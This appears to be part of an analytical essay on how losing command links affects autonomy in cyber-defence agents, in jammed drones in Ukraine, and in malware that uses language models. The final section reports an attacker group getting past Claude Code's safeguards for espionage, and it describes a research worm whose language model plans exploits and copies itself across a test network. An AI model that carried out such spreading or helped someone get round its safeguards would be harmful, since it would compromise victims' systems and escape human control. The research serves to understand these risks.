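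Vignard pointed out that the Red Cross's working definition of an autonomous weapon, one that can select and attack targets without human intervention, would not automatically exclude cyber operations. She still advised against merging the two discussions. Cyber operations raise questions that physical weapons don't, such as what counts as territory or as an armed attack.

### Software that has to defend a vehicle alone

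In 2016 NATO set up a research group on software agents for cyber defence, chaired by Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018; revised September 2019) explains why such an agent would have to work mostly without people.

The scenario is a single vehicle, ship or drone with one or more computers, at least one of which is known or suspected to be infected with enemy malware. In an ordinary organisation, sensors would send data to a central site, where analysts would find the malware and deal with it remotely. In battle, that link may be unavailable because the enemy is jamming the radio or the crew is keeping radio silence to avoid detection. The crew probably has neither the skill nor the time to hunt for malware, and a drone has no crew. The software agent on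 board must therefore find the malware and destroy or weaken it.

The proposed agent works in a cycle. It watches for signs of trouble, such as a changed file or a program probing the network, and compares them with a stored model of its surroundings to work out what is happening. It then plans possible responses, predicts their effects and chooses one. As it carries out the plan, it checks the results and adjusts. It can also cooperate with other agents or with people, and learn from experience.

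The researchers would let the agent delete or quarantine software only on the computer where it resides, and only under rules of engagement. It could copy itself to another friendly computer only in exceptional conditions specified beforehand. They accept that the agent might break the computer it is protecting, and argue that commanders have to weigh this risk against the death or destruction the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing.

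The design calls for a person or an automated command centre to be able to observe the agent, direct it, change its actions and update its software whenever a connection exists. The agent should also report data that help its controllers judge whether they can still trust it. When the connection fails, it carries on by itself. In *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*, Kott (2018) predicts that human control "will often be impossible".

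This is close to the evidence needed for premise 4 of the link-loss argument, that operators would have left a decision to a person if they had had a working link. The designers wanted people in control when the radio worked and gave the agent full authority for when it didn't. However, this was a design on paper, and the researchers had other reasons for wanting autonomy. Kott lists the huge number of machines to defend, the speed of a battle with many robots, the shortage of soldiers and the other demands on their attention. Participants in the Prague workshop wanted agents that react far faster than people can. An army with perfect radios would probably still want such an agent, though it might let it make fewer decisions.

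In the architecture report's main worked example, malware enters a parked vehicle through maintenance equipment and probes the network for the system that handles battle information. An agent notices the probing and alerts the agents on the other systems. The malware still gets into the battle information system and changes a configuration file, but when it tries to take over the radio, the agent there has already blocked changes to the settings. The agents then isolate their systems and start repairs. The example doesn't test the case of a broken link.

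Throughout the example, the vehicle sends alerts to a command centre, and an agent there sends queries back. A maintenance team is on hand to find the malware. The researchers say that other attacks would happen during a mission, when the agents might have to restore the vehicle with very little human help, and their argument depends on this harder case.

Losing the link can also make an agent less capable. In the workshop report, Ryan Thomas and Martin Drašar warn that a lost connection would severely impair agents that rely on it for orders, cooperation or heavy computing. They leave open whether autonomous agents are worth the extra training and certification in systems that need either a stable connection or reliable decisions under all conditions. Kott adds that battlefield computers must be small and use little power, and that enemy interference would limit their use of computing power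 elsewhere. In 2018 he thought AI was not yet advanced enough for the agent he wanted. The same shortage of computing power matters for malware that runs a language model on a victim's computer.

The argument about disrupted communications applies to attack as well as defence, but most of the safeguards don't carry over to attack. The defensive agent runs on its owner's computer, and if the vehicle comes back, a technician can inspect, repair or remove the agent. An attacker usually cannot do this with a program left in someone else's plant.

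### What an operator can no longer do

Suppose a program in a power company's isolated control network is set to cut the electricity to an army headquarters at 3 a.m. on Sunday. On Friday the army moves out, and a hospital moves its patients into the building.

An operator with a live link who learns that the power line supplies a hospital can delete the program in seconds. An order carried on a USB drive might take days to arrive. With no link at all, the operator depends on the program's author having included a suitable check. That check might allow the program to act only if the line carries about as much current as a headquarters uses, but a hospital could use a similar amount.

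The operator also loses the means to assess the damage. A blackout is visible from outside, so satellite pictures or local news may show whether the program worked. Those sources would be much less useful for Stuxnet's attack on the centrifuges, which was probably meant to look like ordinary wear. An attacker who can't tell whether the first attempt succeeded may strike again unnecessarily, or count on damage that never happened.

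The attacker also cannot correct a mistake. If the power company renumbers its switches on Saturday, the program may cut off a different building. If it also repeats the command in a loop, as the 2016 malware in Ukraine did, it will keep cutting off that building until somebody finds the program.

Vignard also asked how the operators of a physical weapon that is out of contact would know that it was working properly and that an enemy had not taken it over. The longer a weapon is deployed, the more time an enemy has to find a flaw in it. She mentioned Heartbleed, a flaw that existed in many of the world's computer systems for nearly two and a half years before anyone discovered it. She asked whether operators could repair such a weapon remotely, recall it or at least shut it down safely. Malware in an isolated network raises the same questions, and because the defenders own the computers it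 runs on, they could study it, or perhaps change it, without its operator finding out.

### The duty to call off an attack

Recall matters legally mainly because of Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war. It requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing their means and methods, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. They must not launch the attack if they expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

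Another clause requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack already under way if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. In the example of the power company, the hospital's arrival would trigger this duty.

Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol, but the United States, Israel and Iran are not. Many governments and lawyers still regard its basic precautions as customary law that binds every state. Article 57 covers only attacks in an armed conflict, so it doesn't apply to copying documents. Whether it applied to Stuxnet is debatable, since the countries involved were not openly at war.

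On a strict reading, Article 57's duty to cancel an attack forbids releasing any weapon that can't be stopped, because the duty would be empty if attackers could make cancelling impossible. But few lawyers would say that Article 57 forbids artillery shells, which armies have long fired and no one can call back. On a more lenient reading, the duty binds only someone who learns of a reason to cancel and can still act on it.

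The lenient reading awkwardly favours attackers who see less. Nothing "becomes apparent" to an operator who receives no reports from malware in an isolated network, so that operator bears less responsibility under this clause. The duties that apply before the attack partly offset this, because an attacker who could have used a tool with a command channel, even a slow one, would have to explain why releasing a tool without one was a reasonable precaution.

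The comparison with artillery is also weaker than it looks. A shell usually lands within a minute or two, so the situation rarely changes while it is in the air. Stuxnet 0.5 could wait about a month for the plant to settle before each attack, and a lot can change in that time, particularly in a war.

Limits stored in a weapon might partly substitute for a person who could cancel its attack. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states restrict the targets, duration, area and scale of use of autonomous weapons, and that people be able to supervise the weapons and deactivate them in time. It therefore treated limits set in advance as necessary, but not as a replacement for the ability to intervene.

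Code can replace some human judgments better than others. It can be quite good at recognising a target, as it was in Stuxnet and Gauss. It is much worse at judging whether harm would be excessive. In an attack on a substation, for example, that depends on who needs the electricity that night and how much the target still matters to the war, and the substation's controller has neither piece of information.

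An expiry date helps because it limits how old the attacker's information can be when the tool acts. Industroyer2, for example, was 16 days old when it was due to run. Limits set in advance are therefore easiest to defend for a narrow tool that acts soon and then stops for good. Stuxnet's sabotage code chose its target carefully but had no known end date, so it would be hard to defend by this standard.

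Adaptive tools would be even harder to assess. Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful. Vignard notes that this review becomes more complicated if a system keeps learning after its release, since it will change as it interacts with its surroundings. The program might then behave differently from the way it did when reviewers tested and approved it.

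### Directive 3000.09 and the exemption for cyberspace

US policy on lost contact covers physical weapons but not cyber operations. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 listed degraded communications as a possible cause of failure. It also said that if communications with an unmanned platform such as a drone degraded or failed, the platform's semi-autonomous weapons were not to select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. The directive thus restricted a weapon's autonomy when the link was lost, whereas the link-loss argument predicts that cyber tools will become more autonomous.

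The policy section of the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), no longer contains that rule. Instead it has a broader requirement that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits their commanders and operators intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. If the link is down, it can only end the engagement. But a weapon still within its limits can apparently continue without contact.

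Healey had understood the 2012 directive to allow autonomous weapons only for non-lethal, non-kinetic force. The 2023 version exempts several cases from a special review by senior officials, including the use of such force against objects. Other autonomous weapons, including lethal ones, generally need approval before formal development and again before first use in the field.

None of these rules applies to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The directive also excludes mines, the oldest kind of weapon that waits for its target without an operator. People familiar with its drafting told Vignard that the exclusion of cyber in 2012 was pragmatic, because working out the special problems of cyber operations would have delayed a policy the department urgently needed for robots. Urgency explains the exclusion in the first version, but it is a less convincing reason for keeping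 it ten years later.

As a result, the directive requires a US drone that has lost contact to stop when it can no longer stay within its limits, but sets no such condition for a program that US forces leave in a foreign power station. The law of war would still apply to that program in an armed conflict, and the US military may have other rules for it that are not public.

Defensive agents on military vehicles are hard to classify under the directive. Kott told Undark in 2018 that it was unclear whether the directive covered cyber-defence software, but that it probably should if an agent's error could have threatening consequences. On a plain reading, the directive exempts the agent as a cyberspace capability, but not the armed vehicle whose computers the agent can disable. The department would therefore have to test the vehicle as a weapon system, and it could hardly leave the agent out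 of those tests.

The January 2023 version of the directive, which excludes cyberspace, is probably still in force but may soon change. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed it as the latest update in March 2026. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum on 5 June ordered the secretary of defense to issue a new directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July, and the department does not appear to have published a new text by early October.

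The Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets in a document approved in April 2026 but not released to the public. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes the document's vision of systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them. The document says US forces may one day need completely autonomous systems because of the speed of future warfare and the progress of adversaries' AI. The quoted passages don't mention lost communications.

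## 2022–2026: drones, jamming and the move to onboard targeting

Attack drones lose contact with their operators far more often than malware does, and much more publicly. In the war in Ukraine, engineers have responded to radio jamming with software that lets a drone finish its attack after the signal fails, and with fibre-optic cables that connect the drone to its pilot and aren't affected by radio jammers. The link-loss argument predicts the software. The cables restore the link and let outsiders see what operators do with it, which is rarely possible in the malware cases.

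### How a drone loses its pilot

Most of the drones at issue are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target while watching video from an onboard camera. The pilot needs one radio signal to carry commands to the drone and another to bring the video back. Long-range drones often also need a satellite-navigation signal such as GPS.

A jammer drowns out a drone's control, video or satellite navigation signal by transmitting strong noise on the same frequency. Jamming the control signal cuts the drone off from commands, while jamming the video signal leaves the pilot unable to see where the drone is going, even if it still responds. Without satellite navigation, a drone may drift off its route. Spoofing, the transmission of false navigation signals, can steer it off course. Jamming methods and the defenses against them change quickly. IEEE Spectrum's *How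 Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an Estonian team who found within three months that their carefully tuned device was obsolete.

Kateryna Bondar's 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, draws on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials to explain why drone pilots often lose the signal just before impact. Russian units put portable jammers around valuable equipment, each covering a radius of about 200 to 300 metres. As the drone approaches, the jamming gets stronger while the signal from the pilot, who may be many kilometres away, gets weaker. The drone also has to descend to hit a target on the ground, and a hill or building may then block the signal.

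Drones can lose their command link long before the final approach. Larger jammers cover much wider areas, and Ukrainian jamming sometimes disrupts Ukrainian drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) includes a complaint from the head of a Ukrainian manufacturer in the summer of 2024. He said Russian jammers stood along the front line instead of near the targets, so pilots had trouble keeping contact from launch. Software that takes over only in the last few hundred metres is little help if the drone can't reach that point.

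### Terminal guidance

Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone through its final approach to a target that a person has selected. CSIS describes how this works in VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system. The pilot flies to the area and searches for a target on the video, while the screen shows how badly interference is affecting the connection. If jamming starts on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction, so it may fly out of the jammed area and regain its link. Once the pilot locks on to a target, the onboard software takes over the flying. The pilot can still make small corrections if the connection survives, but the drone continues on its own if the connection is lost.

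A competing module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law uses one algorithm to track the target in the camera image and another to fly the drone. A neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as the target moves. According to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*, the module guides the drone over the last 400 to 500 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 14 to 18 seconds.

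A person chooses the target, the moment and the effect before the signal fails, and the software only steers. Once the signal is lost, nobody can call off the attack.

A drone's lock on its target can also fail. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

### Do guided drones hit more often?

CSIS puts the success rate of drone strikes at around 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it. A unit that used to send eight or nine drones at a target may need only one or two. These figures, the most widely quoted on the subject, come from interviews with people in several Ukrainian military organisations and companies, who agreed on them. However, some of those companies sell the guidance systems, and Bondar reports no trial in which the same pilots attacked similar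 targets with and without the software.

There are other reasons to treat the gap with caution. Highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time, according to the same paper, so they have much less to gain. It is also unclear which missions count. A pilot must find a target before locking on, so if the higher rate covers only drones that got that far, it leaves out the ones that jamming brought down on the way.

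Jamming may not explain the whole difference. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), a summary of a report by the technology journalist David Hambling, says that jamming brings down at least half of FPV drones before they reach the target. If it brings down exactly half, and those drones would otherwise have hit as often as the rest, eliminating jamming would double the success rate, for example from 15 percent to 30. The rest of the improvement would have to come from solving other problems. Bondar's interviewees named many, including tired or unskilled pilots, fast-moving targets and a signal delay of two to three seconds. If jamming stops four drones in five, eliminating it could account for nearly all of the improvement. No published figures are good enough to settle this. The question matters for the link-loss argument because software that compensates for poor piloting would be useful even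 with a perfect connection.

Developers claimed hit rates of 80 percent, but a National Guard commander who had tested the technology had mixed results, according to Hambling's article. In May 2025, after almost two years of testing, a Ukrainian manufacturer said machine vision was still "raw" on tactical drones. He said the cameras couldn't recognise a target at 500 metres and the software had trouble following moving targets. This is hard to reconcile with CSIS's statement that VGI-9 can hit targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour, though the manufacturer may have been talking about a different product.

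Reports from 2026 describe wider use but don't give comparable hit rates. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, the journalist Axe (2026) says that terminal guidance reached short-range FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and larger fixed-wing drones in 2026, and that the fixed-wing drones began hitting Russian supply convoys relentlessly that spring. He thinks the technology has largely solved the jamming problem. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces was more cautious about target recognition, telling Euromaidan Press (*Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*) that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots spotted. Both could easily be right, since following a truck that a person has already picked out is much easier than finding one.

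### How many there are, and what they cost

Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly two million it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance. It isn't publicly known whether the military met that goal. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, The Fourth Law and the drone maker Vyriy announced mass production of FPV drones with built-in guidance in September 2025, and The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, expected most frontline drones to have something similar within six to nine months, a period that ended in June 2026.

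Manufacturers' totals don't help much. One manufacturer told The Christian Science Monitor in late 2024 that it had sold more than 15,000 copies of its targeting software to drone makers. Another, The Fourth Law, said only that it had sent "more than thousands" of modules to the front, according to an IEEE Spectrum article excerpted by the link blog skybrian-links.

The price is clearer, though that figure also comes from the maker. The Fourth Law's module costs $50 to $100, which RBC-Ukraine puts at less than a tenth of the price of a typical FPV drone. At that price, the module would pay for itself even if it improved the hit rate far less than the interviews suggest.

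### Drones that look for their own targets

Some newer drones use software to choose their targets. The clearest Russian example is the V2U, which Ukrainian analysts know from wrecks. According to the Institute for the Study of War, it reportedly navigates by comparing the ground below with stored images, picks out and classifies targets, and doesn't need an operator's approval to strike. In May 2025 the Ukrainian radio expert Serhii Beskrestnov said Russia was launching as many as 30 to 50 a day and training the drone's AI in the process, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025).

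Ukraine's nearest equivalent may be the Hornet drone. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) relays a BBC account in which a weapons expert at Janes says Ukraine can launch hundreds of these drones towards a rough area over 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets as they find them. The software chooses which vehicle to hit within the area a person has selected.

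Ukrainian drones may have killed Russian soldiers with no human oversight in a test near Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes the reported test, in which the drones used a "Terminator mode", but treats it as unconfirmed. Tom's Hardware quotes the main source, a figure in the Ukrainian defence industry, as saying that there was no connection to the drones at all and no video. If this is true, the operators chose to fight without a link, and jamming wasn't the immediate cause of the drones' autonomy.

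Experts disagree on whether any of this is full autonomy, and CSIS has published both answers. The summary of CSIS's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar* says that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous system in combat. A 2026 paper that Bondar co-wrote for CSIS says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though the V2U comes closest. The two probably differ because they define autonomy differently. A drone that selects a truck and dives at it meets the definition in US Directive 3000.09. The 2026 paper is referring to a drone that could take a goal and work out for itself how to achieve it.

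The Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted drone swarms since 2021, but Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, found no verifiable evidence that anyone had used them. Russia readily tries unfinished systems in combat, so she takes the absence of swarms as a strong sign that they don't work yet.

### Fibre-optic drones

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a spool of glass thread as it flies. The thread carries commands to the drone and video back to the pilot, who needs no radio and keeps a clear picture until impact. Russia used these drones at scale from August 2024 against Ukrainian troops who had crossed into its Kursk region and depended on a single supply road. Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, credits them with helping to make the Ukrainian position unsustainable over seven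 months.

The rise of fibre-optic drones is direct evidence that a better link can compete with autonomy. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the Russian and Ukrainian armies struggled to get machine vision to work at the front in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to mass-producing fibre-optic drones instead. Wire-guided weapons were already decades old, and the technology was simple enough to scale quickly. Russian developers probably didn't want to wait for machine-vision software to mature.

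Range at first seriously limited fibre-optic drones. By January 2026 most Ukrainian units flew them 15 to 25 kilometres, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), and some teams were learning to fly them much further. RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) mentions cables as long as 50 kilometres. That is still well short of the distances at which the Hornet attacks trucks.

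The fibre spool weighs more than a kilogram and shifts the drone's centre of gravity, so designers have to rebalance thrust, power and payload. Bare fibre is also hard to wind, because a kink or an uneven layer can ruin a spool. Ukrainian makers mostly built their own winding machines, while Russia ordered finished spools from China. One Ukrainian crew made several supply runs under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective.

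*Ukraine faces critical drone-production squeeze as optical fiber prices soar* (OSINTukraine, 2026) reports that one Ukrainian manufacturer paid about $5 a kilometre for fibre under an existing contract before his supplier asked for roughly $20 a kilometre more. That increase would raise the cost of 20 kilometres of fibre from about $100, the same as the more expensive version of The Fourth Law's guidance module, to about $500. A fibre-guided drone saves some money because it needs no radio equipment, but a price rise on that scale strengthens the case for guidance software.

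Ukraine has kept buying fibre-optic drones. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total* (2026), the defence ministry's procurement agency delivered 374,000 of them in 2025 and more than 92 percent of that number again by April 2026, nearly three times the previous year's pace. The agency delivered 2.4 million FPV drones of all kinds in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025), so the fibre-optic share was about 16 percent. A Ukrainian officer's estimate for the front line in January 2026 was similar, at most 15 percent of all drones.

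Figures for Russia are less certain. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told RBC-Ukraine that 15 to 20 percent of Russian FPV drones used fibre (*Russia's fiber-optic FPV drones on rise*). The head of a Russian manufacturer claims that Russia makes more than 50,000 fibre-optic drones a month and that production doubled during 2025. One Ukrainian pilot has the impression that the Russians have almost completely switched to fibre. But a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv told the Institute for the Study of War in October 2025 that the Russians there still relied mostly on radio because they lacked trained operators.

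A shortage of pilots is another reason to automate, and it has little to do with jamming. A fibre-optic drone needs a skilled pilot for the whole flight, whereas soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. CSIS estimates that a single FPV strike now takes three to six people. Ukraine is short of soldiers and says openly that it wants machines to replace them in combat, so it would have good reason to automate even if fibre added no cost or weight.

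Engineers have also kept links working in other ways. In 2022 Skydio, a US manufacturer, sent Ukraine a drone that stayed on fixed frequencies, and Russian jamming defeated it. The V-BAT drones that another US company delivered in 2024 switched between frequencies and transmitted at higher power. Relay drones, which pass signals on from the air, extend a pilot's range and carry the signal past hills, but they aren't always available.

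Satellite navigation is a similar case. Russia has fitted its guided bombs with antennas that separate genuine satellite signals from noise, and has increased the number of receiving elements from four to 16. UA.News' *Russian KABs have become more accurate* reports on a study of satellite images by the Ukrainian outlet Texty. In one area in 2025, bombs hit the strips of woodland where troops shelter 1.3 times as often as chance would predict. In another area in 2026, the figure was about 2 to 3.5 times. The study compares different places as well as different years, so the antennas may not account for all of the difference.

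### How far the comparison with malware goes

Stuxnet is the fairest cyber case to set beside these drones.

| | Drone with terminal guidance | Drone that searches an area | Stuxnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What breaks the link | Jamming or terrain, during the flight | Distance or jamming, or the operators do without one | The plant's probable isolation, before the attack |
| Time acting alone | Perhaps 15 seconds | Up to an hour for the V2U | Weeks |
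| Who chose the specific target | The pilot | Software, within an area a person chose | Code, from a description of one plant |
| Can it copy itself? | No | No | Yes |
| What bounds it | Battery and one warhead | Battery and one warhead | End dates for spreading, but none known for the sabotage |
| Does the operator see the result? | Not always | Perhaps from other drones | Probably not directly |

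The first row matters because a jammed link can come back. VGI-9's cruise mode relies on this, flying the drone blind through the jamming so that a pilot might regain control. An attacker has no such prospect at an isolated plant, so the closer cyber equivalent is a company that cuts its connections in a crisis, where the attacker may also hope that the link returns.

What can go wrong depends on how long a weapon operates alone. Fifteen seconds is closer to the flight time of an artillery shell than to Stuxnet's month of waiting, and a tank is unlikely to change much in that time. Longer flights begin to raise the same problem as malware that runs for long periods without contact. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* worries that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could develop an error and threaten friendly troops or civilians.

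Terminal guidance supports the link-loss argument less than it appears to, because jamming led operators to hand over the steering but not the choice of target. The Hornet and the V2U do choose their own targets, but jamming is only one possible reason. Another is that an army launching hundreds of drones towards roads 100 miles away would need hundreds of pilots to pick out the trucks by hand. These drones are also far less selective than Stuxnet, whose code looked for one plant's equipment, while a hunting drone looks for anything that resembles a military vehicle in its training footage. Russian crews have tried to exploit this by putting tyres and fresh paint on their aircraft.

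A drone's battery limits how far and how long it can do harm. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* reports that the V2U can fly for up to an hour at 60 kilometres an hour, so a faulty one is a danger within roughly 60 kilometres and for a few hours at most. Other sources put its range at 80 or 100 kilometres, which is still a limit. Malware runs on its victims' machines and can copy itself far beyond its target, so its author has to write any such limits into the code. Anyone who infers from the tolerable record of guided drones that self-directed malware is safe overlooks this difference.

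Results can be hard to confirm with both drones and cyber tools. The software maker that spoke to The Christian Science Monitor said it couldn't always confirm strikes visually because of heavy jamming around the best targets. The hit rate is therefore hardest to measure where guidance matters most, which is another reason to be wary of the 80 percent figure. But drone crews often work alongside reconnaissance drones, which may be able to film a burning truck from outside the jammed zone, whereas nobody could watch a centrifuge at Natanz wear out.

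Some conclusions from the drone cases do apply to cyber operations. People who expect to lose a link will hand a decision to software that can make it cheaply and tolerably well, and the drone cases suggest that they start with the smallest decision that lets the operation continue without the link. They will also go to considerable expense or effort to keep the link. Ukraine is buying fibre at several times last year's price, and developers of espionage tools built command channels on USB drives. An attacker can't run fibre into a victim's power plant, so the substitutes in cyber operations are slower or need an accomplice. But the preference for keeping the link looks much the same, and it weighs against any claim that jamming or isolation leads directly to autonomy.

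Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises US forces to presume that connectivity will be poor or nonexistent in most future operations, and lists cyber attacks and jamming among the causes. That advice is sensible for drone design and could naturally be extended to cyber weapons, but the success rates of drones with terminal guidance don't apply to them. Terminal guidance works as well as it does because a truck's appearance changes little from week to week and the attacker supplies the camera and the computer. Malware has to run on whatever the victim owns, and two control networks may have almost nothing in common.

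Drone developers can also tolerate more failures. Russia could launch dozens of V2Us a day and use the flights to train the next ones, and a lost FPV drone costs perhaps a thousand dollars. By contrast, Triton's developers made two known attempts on the Saudi safety controllers. Both caused shutdowns, and the second exposed the operation.

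## 2025–2026: malware run by language models, hosted and local

A language model is an AI program that writes text, including commands and code, in response to instructions. Malware that uses one needs a computer to run the model and, unlike a drone, doesn't carry its own. Capable models need far more computing power than most infected machines have, so the attackers known to have used them have mostly relied on hosted models, which run on a provider's servers and require a network connection.

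Malware's reliance on hosted models complicates the argument that lost command links drive autonomy. A language model could give malware the adaptive autonomy that Stuxnet lacked, but malware that depends on a hosted model loses that autonomy when the connection fails, which is when the link-loss argument predicts that its operators will need it. A local model, running on the compromised machine or elsewhere in the same network, would avoid this problem if it were capable enough and the network had a computer that could run it. Four groups of researchers published tests of local models between May and October 2026.

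### Hosted models

LAMEHUG, which CERT-UA reported in July 2025, queries a language model while it runs. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026), which uses Google's name for the malware, PROMPTSTEAL, notes that a state-sponsored group has used it in active operations. The paper adds that the AI-driven intrusions of 2025 and 2026 still relied on very large models or outside services. If a victim disconnects from the internet, such malware can get no further commands from its model. Industroyer2, the 2022 grid malware, ran on a timer and needed no connection when it was due to act, so in this respect the AI malware is less independent than its much simpler predecessor.

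In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which the attackers left far more of the work to a model. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and considers it state-sponsored. The group bypassed the safeguards of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and used it to explore networks, write attack code, and steal passwords and data. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) reports that the tool performed 80 to 90 percent of the operation and that people had to intervene at only four to six critical decision points per campaign.

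Link loss can't explain why GTG-1002 delegated so much to the model, because the model needed a connection to work. The operators could presumably have made many more of the decisions themselves, but chose to make only a handful. Saving labour is the likelier motive, both here and for the attackers who ran a script against Polish wind farms.

CLOSEDQUORUM, which security researchers at Cisco Talos described in September 2026, needs no commands from an operator, but it still depends on a link to commercial AI services. Talos found no confirmed deployment, so how well it would work against a real victim is unknown.

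That dependence lets several parties stop a tool. The victim can block the connection, and the provider can refuse requests, limit their number or close the account. The operator may also have a crude way to recall the tool, because cancelling the account would cut off every copy that relies on it, although commands already received might still run.

In 2025, ESET reported PromptLock as a prototype of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files for money. PromptLock used a locally hosted model to write its attack scripts, and it later turned out to be an academic demonstration. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (Hortea, Romano and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the same project under the name Ransomware 3.0 and points out that its models need server-class hardware. Few of the machines that ransomware infects would have such hardware.

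### A worm that plans its own attacks

The largest test of a local model used a worm that Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, described in June 2026. The worm uses a language model to examine each machine, propose an attack, read the result and try something else if the attack fails. When it gains control of a machine, it installs a copy of itself, which then looks for further targets. Earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so defenders could stop them by repairing the flaws those attacks exploited.

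The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, into a test network of 33 virtual machines running Linux, Windows and software that imitated small connected devices. The worm started on one machine with no information about the others, and received no human help after that.

On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The paper describes the 23.1 machines as 73.8 percent of the network, but they are 70 percent of its 33 machines; 73.8 percent is the share of identified vulnerabilities that the worm exploited. The longest chain of copies ran to seven generations. The worm took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. A traditional worm with a stored attack can spread far faster.

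| Stage | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Identify the vulnerability | 82% of attempts |
| Gain administrator access | 44% of attempts |
| Install a working copy after gaining access | 88% |

The 44 percent figure includes the worm's repeated attempts on difficult machines, which account for a large share of the failures. When the researchers gave every machine equal weight, the rate rose to just over half. In about two-thirds of failed attempts, the worm had found the right flaw and chosen a suitable method, but the attack code contained an error. Guan and colleagues expect better models to make fewer of these errors.

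Repeated attempts made up for many of the worm's failures. If one copy failed against a machine, another could try a different plan. The script used against the Polish wind farms could not do this.

The worm was adaptive, but Guan and colleagues had decided much of its behavior in advance. They divided each attack into fixed stages and wrote software that made the model abandon a line of attack after repeated failures. The model kept making mistakes in the routine work of installing a copy, so they wrote tools for that too. They argue that this software explains why a fairly small model did well at a task that earlier evaluations had found too hard for such models. The worm also had a simple goal, to reach as many machines as possible, whereas Stuxnet had to find one plant and leave others alone.

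The worm also exploited three vulnerabilities that became public in 2026, after its model's training had ended. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on machines with those vulnerabilities, with the help of published information that it could look up as it ran. An isolated copy would have only the information it carried, which would gradually go out of date as new flaws were found.

### Was the worm offline?

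The researchers cut the test network off from the internet but left the worm connected to its model. In the 15 main runs, the model ran on 30 graphics processors (GPUs), all outside the target network. Each copy of the worm sent its requests to the copy that had created it, and the requests passed up the chain to the first machine, which sent them to the GPUs. The answers returned by the same route. A break in that chain would presumably have left every copy beyond it unable to plan.

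The reason was a shortage of suitable GPUs. Five of the 33 machines represented computers with GPUs, but the researchers had only 30 GPUs for 15 simultaneous runs, and the model needed one with 80 gigabytes of memory. Comparable cards reportedly cost $25,000 to $40,000 each.

In a separate test of the missing step, the researchers gave the worm administrator passwords for the five machines, which now had real GPUs, and had it install both the model and a copy of itself. This worked in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8 percent). Installing an ordinary copy, which could use a model elsewhere, worked in 30 of the 32.

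Guan and colleagues argue that the shared GPUs did not inflate the worm's overall success, because a copy that can't set up its own model is designed to fall back on one that is already running. They concede that the worm may have spread faster than it would for an attacker starting with a single GPU. Their argument is reasonable for a company network with a working connection to infected machines outside, but not for an isolated plant, where the worm would have no earlier model to fall back on.

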